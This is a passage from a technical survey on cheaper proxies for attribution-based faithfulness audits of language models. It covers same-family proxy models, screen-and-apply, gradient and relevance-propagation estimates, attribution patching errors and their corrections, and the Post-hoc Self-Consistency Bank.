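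Same-family proxies look much worse on short classification tasks. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two tasks and compared the three most influential words for each input. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words on both models' lists by the number on either list, so sharing one word out of three gives 0.2. The average overlap was 0.17 to 0.21 with LIME and 0.26 to 0.57 with SHAP, an implementation of Shapley values. Random choices from 25 words would give about 0.08. The models' accuracies differed by less than six percentage points.

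Some of the disagreement under LIME may be noise, because two LIME runs on the same model can pick different words. The type of task probably matters too. Any competent model has to use the one sentence in a document that contains the answer, but it could recognize that two short sentences are paraphrases from many different words. Faithfulness audits often use short questions of the second type, such as those in e-SNLI, so the AttriBoT correlations may not hold for them.

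The AttriBoT paper also recommends deleting duplicate text before computing leave-one-out scores, since redundant parts otherwise score near zero. In an audit, that would change the prompt the model answered. It is safer to keep the original prompt and remove all copies of a passage together when scoring it.

### Sketching all the scores at once

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, instead use only the target model. They give each part i a weight w_i, which is 0 when the part is fully present and 1 when it is gone. Intermediate values weaken the model's attention to the part, so the model's output is a smooth function φ(w). One backward pass gives the slope of φ with respect to every weight, and these slopes would predict every LOO score exactly if φ were linear.

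The algorithm estimates the curvature from random directions. Suppose φ(w) = wᵀAw for some symmetric matrix A. Removing part i alone changes the output by A_ii, while the other entries of A describe joint effects between pairs. The algorithm draws a random vector g whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and gets the product Ag from a single differentiated run. Then

$$g_i(Ag)_i=A_{ii}\,g_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}A_{ij}\,g_i g_j$$

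The sum on the right averages to zero over many draws, which leaves A_ii. Each draw gives an estimate for every part at once. The full algorithm extends this to higher-order effects using random complex numbers and runs exact LOO on the parts whose estimates look least reliable.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. If T⁽ʳ⁾ contains all the r-th order coefficients in the Taylor expansion of φ, then for some function α and every positive B,

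$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

In other words, effects that involve many parts at once have to shrink quickly. If α also stays bounded as the context grows, about √log(1/ε)/ε calls are enough to estimate every LOO score to within an error proportional to ε, regardless of the number of parts. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same access to the model can use fewer calls, up to a constant factor.

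So far, these bounds are of little practical use for most audits. Each call computes higher-order derivatives, which takes more work than an ordinary run and requires the model's weights. The constants in the proof are also large. With ε = 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, they imply more than 13,000 calls, so removing each part directly takes less computation unless the context has more parts than that. Fewer calls may be enough in practice. In the paper's one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama answered a question about 12 short passages, and eight random directions per trial gave usable estimates. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that plain LOO might have been faster at that size.

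### Predicting LOO scores from attention

An auditor who has many answers to score from one model may want to train a small predictor of that model's LOO scores. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) did this for System 1 models, the kind that Delaunay studied. They computed LOO scores for the sentences and table rows of 44,747 training examples. They also recorded how strongly each attention head attended from the end of the prompt to each sentence or row. They then trained a linear model to predict the LOO scores from these attention values.

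After training, the predictor uses the same run that produces the answer and makes that run 2% to 7% longer. LOO took 33 to 36 times as long. But collecting the LOO scores for training took roughly 400,000 runs, at about eight parts per example, and each audited model needs its own predictor. With that many runs, an auditor could compute exact LOO for nearly 11,000 answers at 37 parts per document, the average in the test data.

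The predictor also probably doesn't measure the same thing as LOO. Cheng and colleagues tested it against evidence that people had marked. Although it had learned only from LOO scores, it ranked a marked passage first more often than LOO did on 20 of 24 models. It often found the right evidence when the model's answer was wrong. When they put a wrong answer or a placeholder into the question, its accuracy barely changed, while LOO's fell, in some cases by 60% or more.

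Cheng and colleagues count this as robustness, which is reasonable because they wanted evidence for the correct answer. In a faithfulness audit it would be a defect, because the attributions should change if a misleading suggestion in the prompt changes what the model relies on. An auditor who trains such a predictor should therefore test it on leave-one-out scores from new answers, and look separately at the answers the model got wrong.

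### Testing a proxy model before using it

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes screen-and-apply, a procedure that tests whether a small proxy model can stand in for an expensive target model. The paper uses it for LIME and KernelSHAP, with 1,000 altered copies of each input. Both methods explain a model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour on these copies. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately the simpler model predicts the target's behaviour on altered inputs, even when that model was fitted to the proxy.

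The screening asks whether the proxy's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own. For each sampled input i, it calculates

$$d_i=q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i)-0.9\,q_{\text{target}}(x_i)$$

where q is the fidelity. After each new input, it computes a 99% confidence interval for the average of d. It accepts the proxy when the whole interval is above zero, rejects it when the whole interval is below, and otherwise draws another input, up to a maximum of 50. Suppose the proxy's explanations average 0.88 and the target's own average 0.92. The average of d is then 0.88 − 0.828, or 0.052. If d has a standard deviation of 0.08, the interval after 20 inputs extends 0.051 either side, so the proxy just passes.

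A proxy that passes still has to give the same answer as the target model on each input. When the answers differ, the procedure computes the explanation on the target model instead, which takes the full amount of compute.

The experiments covered 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, and Qwen and Llama models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and answering short-answer questions, with three further datasets as a check. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations on all six datasets. The screening rarely accepted a bad proxy, with an average precision of 98.9%, but checking the interval after every input raises the chance of a false acceptance above the nominal 1%.

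Liu, Yu and colleagues report a cost reduction of 88.2% for GPT-4o, the most expensive model in the study, but savings were often lower. With LIME on the exam questions, the average saving was 71% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-4o mini. Even when the proxies ran locally at little cost, GPT-4o's explanations for those questions cost 18% of the original price, probably mostly because of the inputs on which the models disagreed.

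An explanation can also pass the 90% threshold without identifying any important words. Suppose the target's answer stays the same on 85% of the altered inputs. An empty explanation, which gives every word a score of zero and always predicts the original answer, then has a fidelity of 0.85. If the target's own explanations score 0.92, the threshold is 90% of that, or 0.828, and the empty explanation passes. An auditor should include it as a baseline.

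There is better evidence that the proxies' explanations contain real information. Liu, Yu and colleagues used attributions to decide which examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could delete 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own attributions, 55% using a proxy's, and 46% when choosing at random. The proxies' attributions provided about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own did.

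The same-answer check is even weaker, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measures it as one minus the Spearman correlation between two models' attributions on an input where their predictions match. An auditor could calculate this measure on a small sample of the inputs that pass the check.

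### Ranking two targets through one proxy

Screen-and-apply has a serious limitation for ranking models. If two targets both match the proxy's answer, it assigns both the proxy's attributions and misses any difference in what drove their answers. In the penguin example, two models wrote identical text but had CC-SHAP scores of 0.97 and 0.19. With a shared proxy, they would get the same score.

AttriBoT avoids part of this problem because it scores each target's own response. If one model explains its "No" with "Flightless birds" and another with "Penguins swim instead", the proxy may attribute the two explanations to different words in the prompt, so the scores can differ. But the target affects the score only through the text it wrote. A shared proxy can show that, by its own attributions, an explanation depends on a different part of the prompt from the answer. It can't show that a target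 followed a hint without mentioning it, unless the proxy happens to react to the hint in the same way.

The auditor could instead give each target a proxy from its own family, but then a difference in scores may come from differences between the small models. Family also doesn't reliably predict how well a proxy fits. The table shows the fidelity, in percent, of LIME explanations on the film reviews, apparently including inputs on which the models disagreed.

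| Explanations from | Tested on Qwen 2.5 72B | Tested on Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9 | 83.0 |

As a proxy, Qwen 7B reached 97% of the target model's own fidelity when the target was the larger Qwen, but only 88% when it was Llama 70B. An audit that used Qwen 7B for both would introduce an error that differs between the two targets. For Llama 70B, the smallest Qwen in the table did as well as Llama 8B.

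The choice of proxy model also matters when the target model is only available through an API. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, ran LOO on small open models to trace actions that GPT-4.1 had taken as an agent. LOO ranked the annotated source of the action first in 45% of cases with one 2-billion-parameter model and in 32% with another. The annotations describe what the visible record supports, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what GPT-4.1 had used.

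When the proxy and the target disagree on an input, screen-and-apply uses the target to explain it. An auditor on a tight budget may be tempted to drop these inputs, but they could be the most informative in the audit, for example if the target followed a misleading hint and the proxy ignored it. Keeping them also has a drawback. If one target disagrees with the proxy on 5% of inputs and another on 20%, their averages mix proxy-based and target-based explanations in different proportions.

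Re-scoring on the target avoids most of these problems, because the final scores come from the model under audit. The proxy may still discard a part that only the target relied on. To test for this, the auditor can run the target once more with only the surviving parts and check how far the log-probability of its response falls compared with the full prompt. If it falls a lot, the proxy discarded something important and the auditor should keep more parts. For a self-consistency score, the target should score the same surviving parts for the answer and the explanation, or the cosine similarity will compare different lists.

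An auditor who has to rely on the proxy's scores to save compute should at least check whether they are specific to each target model. This takes exact LOO on perhaps 50 answers for each of two trial models, using the same questions and responses for both. Suppose the proxy's scores have a correlation of 0.90 with model A's, and model B's scores have a correlation of 0.92 with model A's. The proxy then describes A no better than B does, and it is unlikely to distinguish the two models.

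## Using gradients instead of interventions

Most of the shortcuts so far still require removing part of the prompt and running a model again. Gradients estimate the effect of a change from the slope of the output, without making the change. One backward pass gives these estimates for every word or every internal component at once. On a 100-word prompt, one forward and one backward pass can replace 101 runs, and in a layer with 14,336 neurons, three passes can replace more than 14,000.

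A gradient only describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, but deleting a word is a large change. This error differs from model to model, so gradients can be an excellent proxy for one model and useless for another. Computing them also requires the model's weights, so they can't be used on a model available only through an API.

### The estimate and its error

Let a be the numbers that represent one word, or the activation of one component. Let M(a) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer, and let δ be the change to a. Taylor's theorem splits the effect of the change into a part that the gradient predicts and a part that it misses:

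$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\underbrace{\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta}_{\text{estimate}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi}_{\text{error}}$$

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and Φ contains the higher-order terms. If the output is linear in a, the estimate is exact. Otherwise the error grows faster than δ, because doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term.

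For a word, δ is the filler's embedding minus the word's own. Gradient × input uses an all-zero filler and reverses the sign because it estimates how far the output will fall.

The estimate fails completely for M(a) = min(1, 2a) because of the saturation problem from the penguin example. The output rises until a reaches 0.5 and is flat after that. Moving a from 1 to 0 changes M by −1, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so the predicted effect is zero. Adding the second-order term doesn't help, because the second derivative at 1 is also zero.

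Integrated gradients handles saturation by averaging the slope along the whole path. With four steps from 1 to 0, the midpoints are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, and the slopes there are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Their average is 1, and multiplying it by the change of −1 gives the correct answer, −1. The method needs one backward pass per step.

For M(a) = a², adding the second-order term removes all the error in the gradient estimate. Moving a from 1 to 0 again changes M by −1. The slope at 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate is −2. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, and the corrected estimate is −2 + 1 = −1.

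### Which attribution a gradient approximates

Integrated gradients usually moves all the inputs together, from a baseline b (such as a prompt made of filler) to the real input x. The score of input j is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b+t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt$$

Integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output for the input x and for the baseline b, as Shapley values do. The individual scores can also match. Suppose the output is the product of three inputs with the values 2, 3 and 4. Setting any one of them to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so leave-one-out (LOO) gives each input a score of 24, and so does gradient × input. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input a score of 8.

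The same match holds for any sum of products in which no input appears twice in the same product. For example, if two sentences are redundant, so that either is enough, the output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. When both are present, both slopes are zero, so gradient × input wrongly scores both sentences zero, as LOO does. Integrated gradients gives each 0.5.

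This suggests using gradient × input as a proxy for LOO, and integrated gradients as a proxy for a reference measure based on Shapley values. But a language model is not a sum of such products. Integrated gradients also uses word representations partway between filler and prompt, which the model never saw in training, so the match could be poor in practice.

### Relevance propagation and LOO

Relevance propagation also scores every input in one backward pass. Starting from the output, it uses a fixed rule at each layer to divide the score among the numbers that produced it, so the total stays roughly the same.

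*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether relevance propagation reproduces LOO. AttnLRP, a recent version of the method, splits the score of a product equally between its two factors. In the paper's first example, the product of 2, 3 and 4, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). So two models that compute the same function can get different attributions, which is a drawback in a tool for comparing models. The effect also appeared in two small image classifiers that differed only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and almost none with LOO.

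You et al. then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge film reviews. The SST reviews are single sentences, and the IMDB reviews are much longer. The table shows each method's average correlation with LOO and its score on a deletion test. The deletion score is higher when removing the top-ranked words first does more damage than removing the bottom-ranked words first.

| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
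|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants instead of passing relevance scores back through them. This helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. blame the attention softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights. When several large scores are nearly equal, the weights look flat and their slopes are a poor guide to the effect of removing one input, which could be large.

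None of these methods is a good enough proxy for LOO. But both versions of relevance propagation did better than LOO on the deletion test, by a factor of two on the long reviews. A long review probably repeats its verdict, so LOO would give many of the decisive words scores near zero. This weakness in LOO may partly explain the low correlation on IMDB. An auditor whose reference measure uses Shapley values should compare relevance propagation with those values directly.

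That explanation doesn't account for the failure of integrated gradients. On IMDB, removing the words it ranked highest did less damage than removing those it ranked lowest. The method works well on simple products, but this evidently didn't carry over to BERT, at least with the baseline in this experiment.

### A benchmark with known attributions

Researchers can also test attribution methods on data built so that the correct attributions are known. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated datasets with 20 columns, only five or six of which determined each row's class, and trained a small network on each dataset. The first rule for assigning classes was linear, the second included sines and squares, and the third consisted mostly of products of columns. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between each method's attributions and the known ones.

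| Method | Linear | Sines and squares | Products | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | about 33 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | about 15 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | about 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, multiplies each gradient by a matrix that keeps the directions in which gradients were consistently large on the training data and discards the rest. It was 350 to 1,650 times faster than the version of SHAP tested, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. Plain gradient × input was faster still. On the two nonlinear rules, integrated gradients with 50 steps took about 200 times as long as gradient × input and improved the correlation by at most 0.003.

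The speeds are more informative than the ranking, because the known attributions favour some of the methods. For the nonlinear rules, Katakam defined the known attributions as gradient × input applied to the rule itself. When a rule multiplies columns, this definition credits each column with the whole joint effect, as LOO would, while Shapley values divide the effect among the columns. SHAP therefore scores lower here even when it computes Shapley values correctly.

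The benchmark also measures fidelity to the rule, not to the network. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training data with deliberately noisy labels, so they must have memorised some of the noise, perhaps using the irrelevant columns. AGOP-IxG gave those columns the least credit on every dataset, which made its attributions tidier but less faithful if the networks did use them. Katakam notes that the network may have used irrelevant columns on rows it got wrong, and excludes those rows from the scores, but it could have done so on the other rows too.

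The two real datasets had no known attributions, so Katakam took the columns that each method ranked highest, replaced their values with the column averages, retrained the network and measured the drop in accuracy. All five methods scored nearly the same. AGOP-IxG ranked last on one dataset and third on the other.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

A faithfulness measure can also attribute an output to parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt. Atkinson and colleagues did this when they compared the components behind a model's choices with those behind its reports. The reference method for this is activation patching. For the penguin question, the auditor would run the model on "Can penguins fly" and "Can sparrows fly" and save the activations from both, then rerun the penguin prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the sparrow prompt. If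 the probability of "No" drops sharply, that component carried information relevant to the answer.

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between each component's two activations by the gradient, which is the first-order estimate above with δ equal to that difference. Both methods depend on the choice of contrasting prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by ranking components from gradients over paraphrases of one prompt.

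An early comparison, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), found only a weak correlation between attribution patching and activation patching scores for the connections in a small model that completed Python documentation. The R² was 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't show this. With a correlation of 0.52, a slope of 0.531 means that the two sets of scores had almost the same spread, so the slope mostly reflects the weak correlation. They have better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying connections. When they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other, the output levelled off along the way, so the initial gradient overestimated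 the full effect.

Attribution patching still roughly matched or outperformed a much slower method, based on activation patching, at finding the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand. This task is easier than estimating the size of every effect because it only requires finding the few components that matter.

Syed and colleagues also note that attribution patching fails for some choices of the output M. Some measures use KL divergence, which measures how far the altered output distribution is from the original. Before any change, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching scores every component zero. An auditor using gradients needs an output that can either rise or fall from its starting value, such as the log-probability of the answer.

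More recent evidence shows how much the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching in eight language models on the task of identifying who receives an object in sentences about two people. It also introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation without adding passes through the model. The table shows Pearson correlations with activation patching over 100 prompts, for the outputs of the attention layers and of the feed-forward layers.

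| Model | Attribution patching, attention | Attribution patching, feed-forward | Relevance patching, attention | Relevance patching, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.961 | 0.551 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.981 | 0.507 | 0.986 | 0.967 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.903 | 0.948 |
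| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.933 | 0.717 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.569 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

For feed-forward layers, attribution patching ranged from useless in GPT-2 Large to very good in Gemma. For attention, the largest model had the lowest correlation in all three families with more than one model, and in two of them the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below 0.5. Validating a proxy on small models and then applying it to a large one is therefore risky, since testing only GPT-2 Small and Medium would have given no warning of the drop in GPT-2 Large.

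Relevance patching did better in almost every case, and its results varied far less across models. But its worst result was on Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the study. It also needs rules chosen for each architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied one rule to the Qwen and Gemma models that the other models didn't need. Choosing rules this way is probably unavoidable, but it is another reason the error may differ between the models in an audit.

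### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds when a component is changed, rather than to the component's own curvature. For feed-forward neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature left errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

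Their remedy is to compute the second-order term through the whole network. They also use it to calculate a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R}=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

This score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. For M(a) = a² it equals 2 / (2 × 2), or 0.5, and the true error is also half the estimate. In Pythia 410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that far off.

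The score is less helpful under saturation. For min(1, 2a), the estimate and the second-order term are both zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is zero, so the score still flags the component, but the correction leaves the estimate at zero.

A single correction can also overshoot. For M(a) = a³ and a change in a from 1 to 0, the true effect is −1. The gradient estimate is −3 and the second-order term adds 3, so the corrected estimate is 0. Zhang and Wang therefore split the change into K smaller steps and correct each one, which shrinks the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². In the cubic example, the estimate is −0.75 with two steps and −0.96 with five.

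They tested the correction on attention heads and neurons for 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows six of these combinations. Each figure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
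| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction nearly eliminated the error in some cases and barely reduced it in others. With the same five steps, Llama's error fell by 82% on the name task, which resembles the one in the relevance patching study, and by 8% on recalling facts. On the name task, the errors for GPT-2 and Pythia differ by about 4 points before correction and by 15 after. Correcting every model in the same way can therefore widen the difference in error between them.

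Large errors don't always ruin the ranking of components. For Gemma 2 2B on facts, attribution patching had an error above 50% on the top five, but its Kendall's tau with activation patching over all attention heads was 0.72. In Pythia 410M, tau was only 0.35. One GPT-2 head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect more than fourfold and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

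The plain estimate covers every component with one backward pass, but the exact second-order term takes another backward pass for each component, and the five-step version takes ten. Activation patching gives a component's true effect with one forward pass, which takes about half the computation of a backward pass. An auditor with enough compute to correct a component's estimate therefore normally has enough to measure its effect directly. The diagnosis is still useful because it explains why an estimate can be bad even when the component looks simple.

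### The same proxy in two robot controllers

The clearest warning about comparing models with gradients comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They asked how much the movements depend on the instruction and where in each model the instruction has its effect.

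Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms ("apple" with "fruit"), reversing directions ("left" with "right"), naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the whole instruction. The output M was the error between the model's predicted movement and the demonstrated one. For each layer of the part of the model that generates movements, they used attribution patching to estimate how M would change if the layer's activation under the altered instruction were restored to its value under the original one. They then ran activation patching on a subset of the layers to check these estimates.

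| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Attribution patching worked almost as well as direct intervention in GR00T but was close to useless in π0.5. The reported p-value implies about 62 data points for π0.5, which would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.33 for the Pearson correlation if the points were independent. Too little data is therefore unlikely to explain the weak correlation.

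Attribution patching's worst failures in π0.5 came from reversed directions. In four layers, it predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching measured strongly negative effects, down to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions improved the rank correlation somewhat but hardly changed the Pearson correlation, so the problem wasn't limited to that kind of alteration. Attribution patching also underestimated most of the other effects in π0.5, especially in early layers. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up there because the change passes through more nonlinear layers before reaching the output.

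It is not clear why GR00T was unaffected. One possible reason is that it has separate layers for reading the instruction, while π0.5 mixes the instruction into the same attention layers that produce the movement. But the models differ in many other ways too, and Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis. They could not have known from the attribution patching scores alone which model to distrust.

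The paper concludes from the size of the attribution patching effects that GR00T is more sensitive to language than π0.5. But attribution patching underestimates the effects in π0.5, so part of that difference could come from the proxy. Activation patching on the same layers of both models would be a safer basis for the claim, provided the two models' errors are on comparable scales.

### What this does to a ranking of models

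Suppose an auditor scores explanations by the cosine similarity between the components behind the answer and those behind the explanation, and two models both have a true similarity of 0.90. If the estimation errors are random and unrelated between answer and explanation, they lower the measured similarity to about 0.90 × r², where r is the correlation between the estimated and true attributions. If r is 0.946 for the first model and 0.089 for the second, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.01, even though they are equally consistent.

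Errors that the answer and the explanation share instead raise the measured similarity. Suppose the true attributions over four components are (1, 0, 0, 0) for the answer and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the explanation, so their similarity is 0. If the gradient overestimates every effect by 1, they become (2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 1), and their similarity rises to 0.86. This is a realistic worry because Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign, and that a component's error often recurs across prompts.

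A proxy validated on one model may therefore fail on another, giving scores that are too high or too low. This risk was smaller for Atkinson and colleagues, because all their models were versions of Qwen3-32B, than it is for an auditor who compares models from different companies.

### Agreement between gradient methods is weak evidence

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) give a reason not to trust attribution methods just because they agree. An auditor without the compute for exact interventions might otherwise rely on that agreement. They worked with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but there are far more of them, so attribution methods that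 need less compute are especially appealing.

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, called probes, on 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small to predict whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction. Then they steered the model by raising one feature at a time and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

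With a nonlinear probe, the rankings of 116 features by SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the size of the steering effects were only 0.28 for SHAP and for integrated gradients, and 0.20 for gradient × input. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were all slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

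Gradient error does not explain all of this. The attributions explain the probe, while steering acts on GPT-2, and a probe can rely on features that the rest of GPT-2 does not use. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested a linear probe, for which the gradient is exact and all three methods give the same scores. The correlation with the size of the steering effects was still only 0.26. So the main problem is probably the mismatch between probe and model, and the methods agreed with one another because they all explained the same probe.

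Their test with known edits found another asymmetry. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the changed features from random ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. These results come from one small model and one layer, but a low attribution score seems to be poor evidence that a feature didn't matter.

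### Checking the gradients in each model

As a safeguard, the auditor needs to measure some of the effects exactly in every model they want to rank. The components with the largest estimates influence a cosine similarity most, so it makes sense to replace those estimates with exact values. Measuring a random sample of the other components shows how wrong the remaining estimates are and whether the gradient missed anything important.

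Zhang and colleagues tested this combination in a method called Guided-AP. On each prompt, it measures a small sample of neurons spread evenly over high and low estimates, and shifts the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error. It uses its remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. A sample of 32 to 64 neurons gave most of this improvement.

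The sample has to represent the typical component, so an auditor who checks only the components with the largest estimates can't assume that the same error applies to the rest. When Zhang and colleagues applied the median error of those top components to the others, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on one task in Gemma.

For each model separately, Zhang and colleagues also estimated each component's usual error from some prompts and used it to correct the component's average effect on other prompts. On the fact-recall task, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in both Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On the name task, it raised the error in Qwen2.5 7B by 52%, so even a correction fitted to the same model needs to be tested on new prompts.

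For an audit, about 20 saved answers per model is a reasonable start. On each one, the auditor could measure the 50 components with the largest estimates and a new random sample of 64 others, for a total of about 2,300 runs per model for one set of attributions. Drawing a new sample for each answer matters because important components are rare. Suppose a model has 1,000 components outside the top 50, and the gradient badly underestimates five of them on every prompt. A single sample of 64 has only a 28% chance of including any of the five, while 20 different samples will almost certainly include at least one.

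The auditor should report the correlation between estimated and exact effects separately for the top 50 components and the random sample. Most randomly sampled components have effects near zero, so a low correlation there may do little harm, but a low correlation among the top 50 is serious. The auditor should also calculate the final faithfulness score twice on the measured components, once from the exact effects and once from the estimates. The average difference between the two scores is a rough estimate of the proxy's error in that model. If that error differs between two models by as much as their scores do, the auditor can't use gradients to rank them and should run exact interventions on both, even though that means testing fewer answers.

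## Changing the attribution method inside a self-consistency score

An auditor can keep CC-SHAP's comparison between answer and explanation but replace the Shapley values with attributions from another method. Admoni and colleagues did this for tens of thousands of answers, once with LIME and once with integrated gradients. The two versions agree so poorly that they rank two Llama models in opposite order.

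### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank is a collection of answers and explanations from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ECQA and CODAH, which test common sense, and from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which test school science. After each answer, the model wrote five different explanations. The bank contains over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. There are about 21,400 questions, so the totals seem to include each question four times, once for each combination of model and attribution method.

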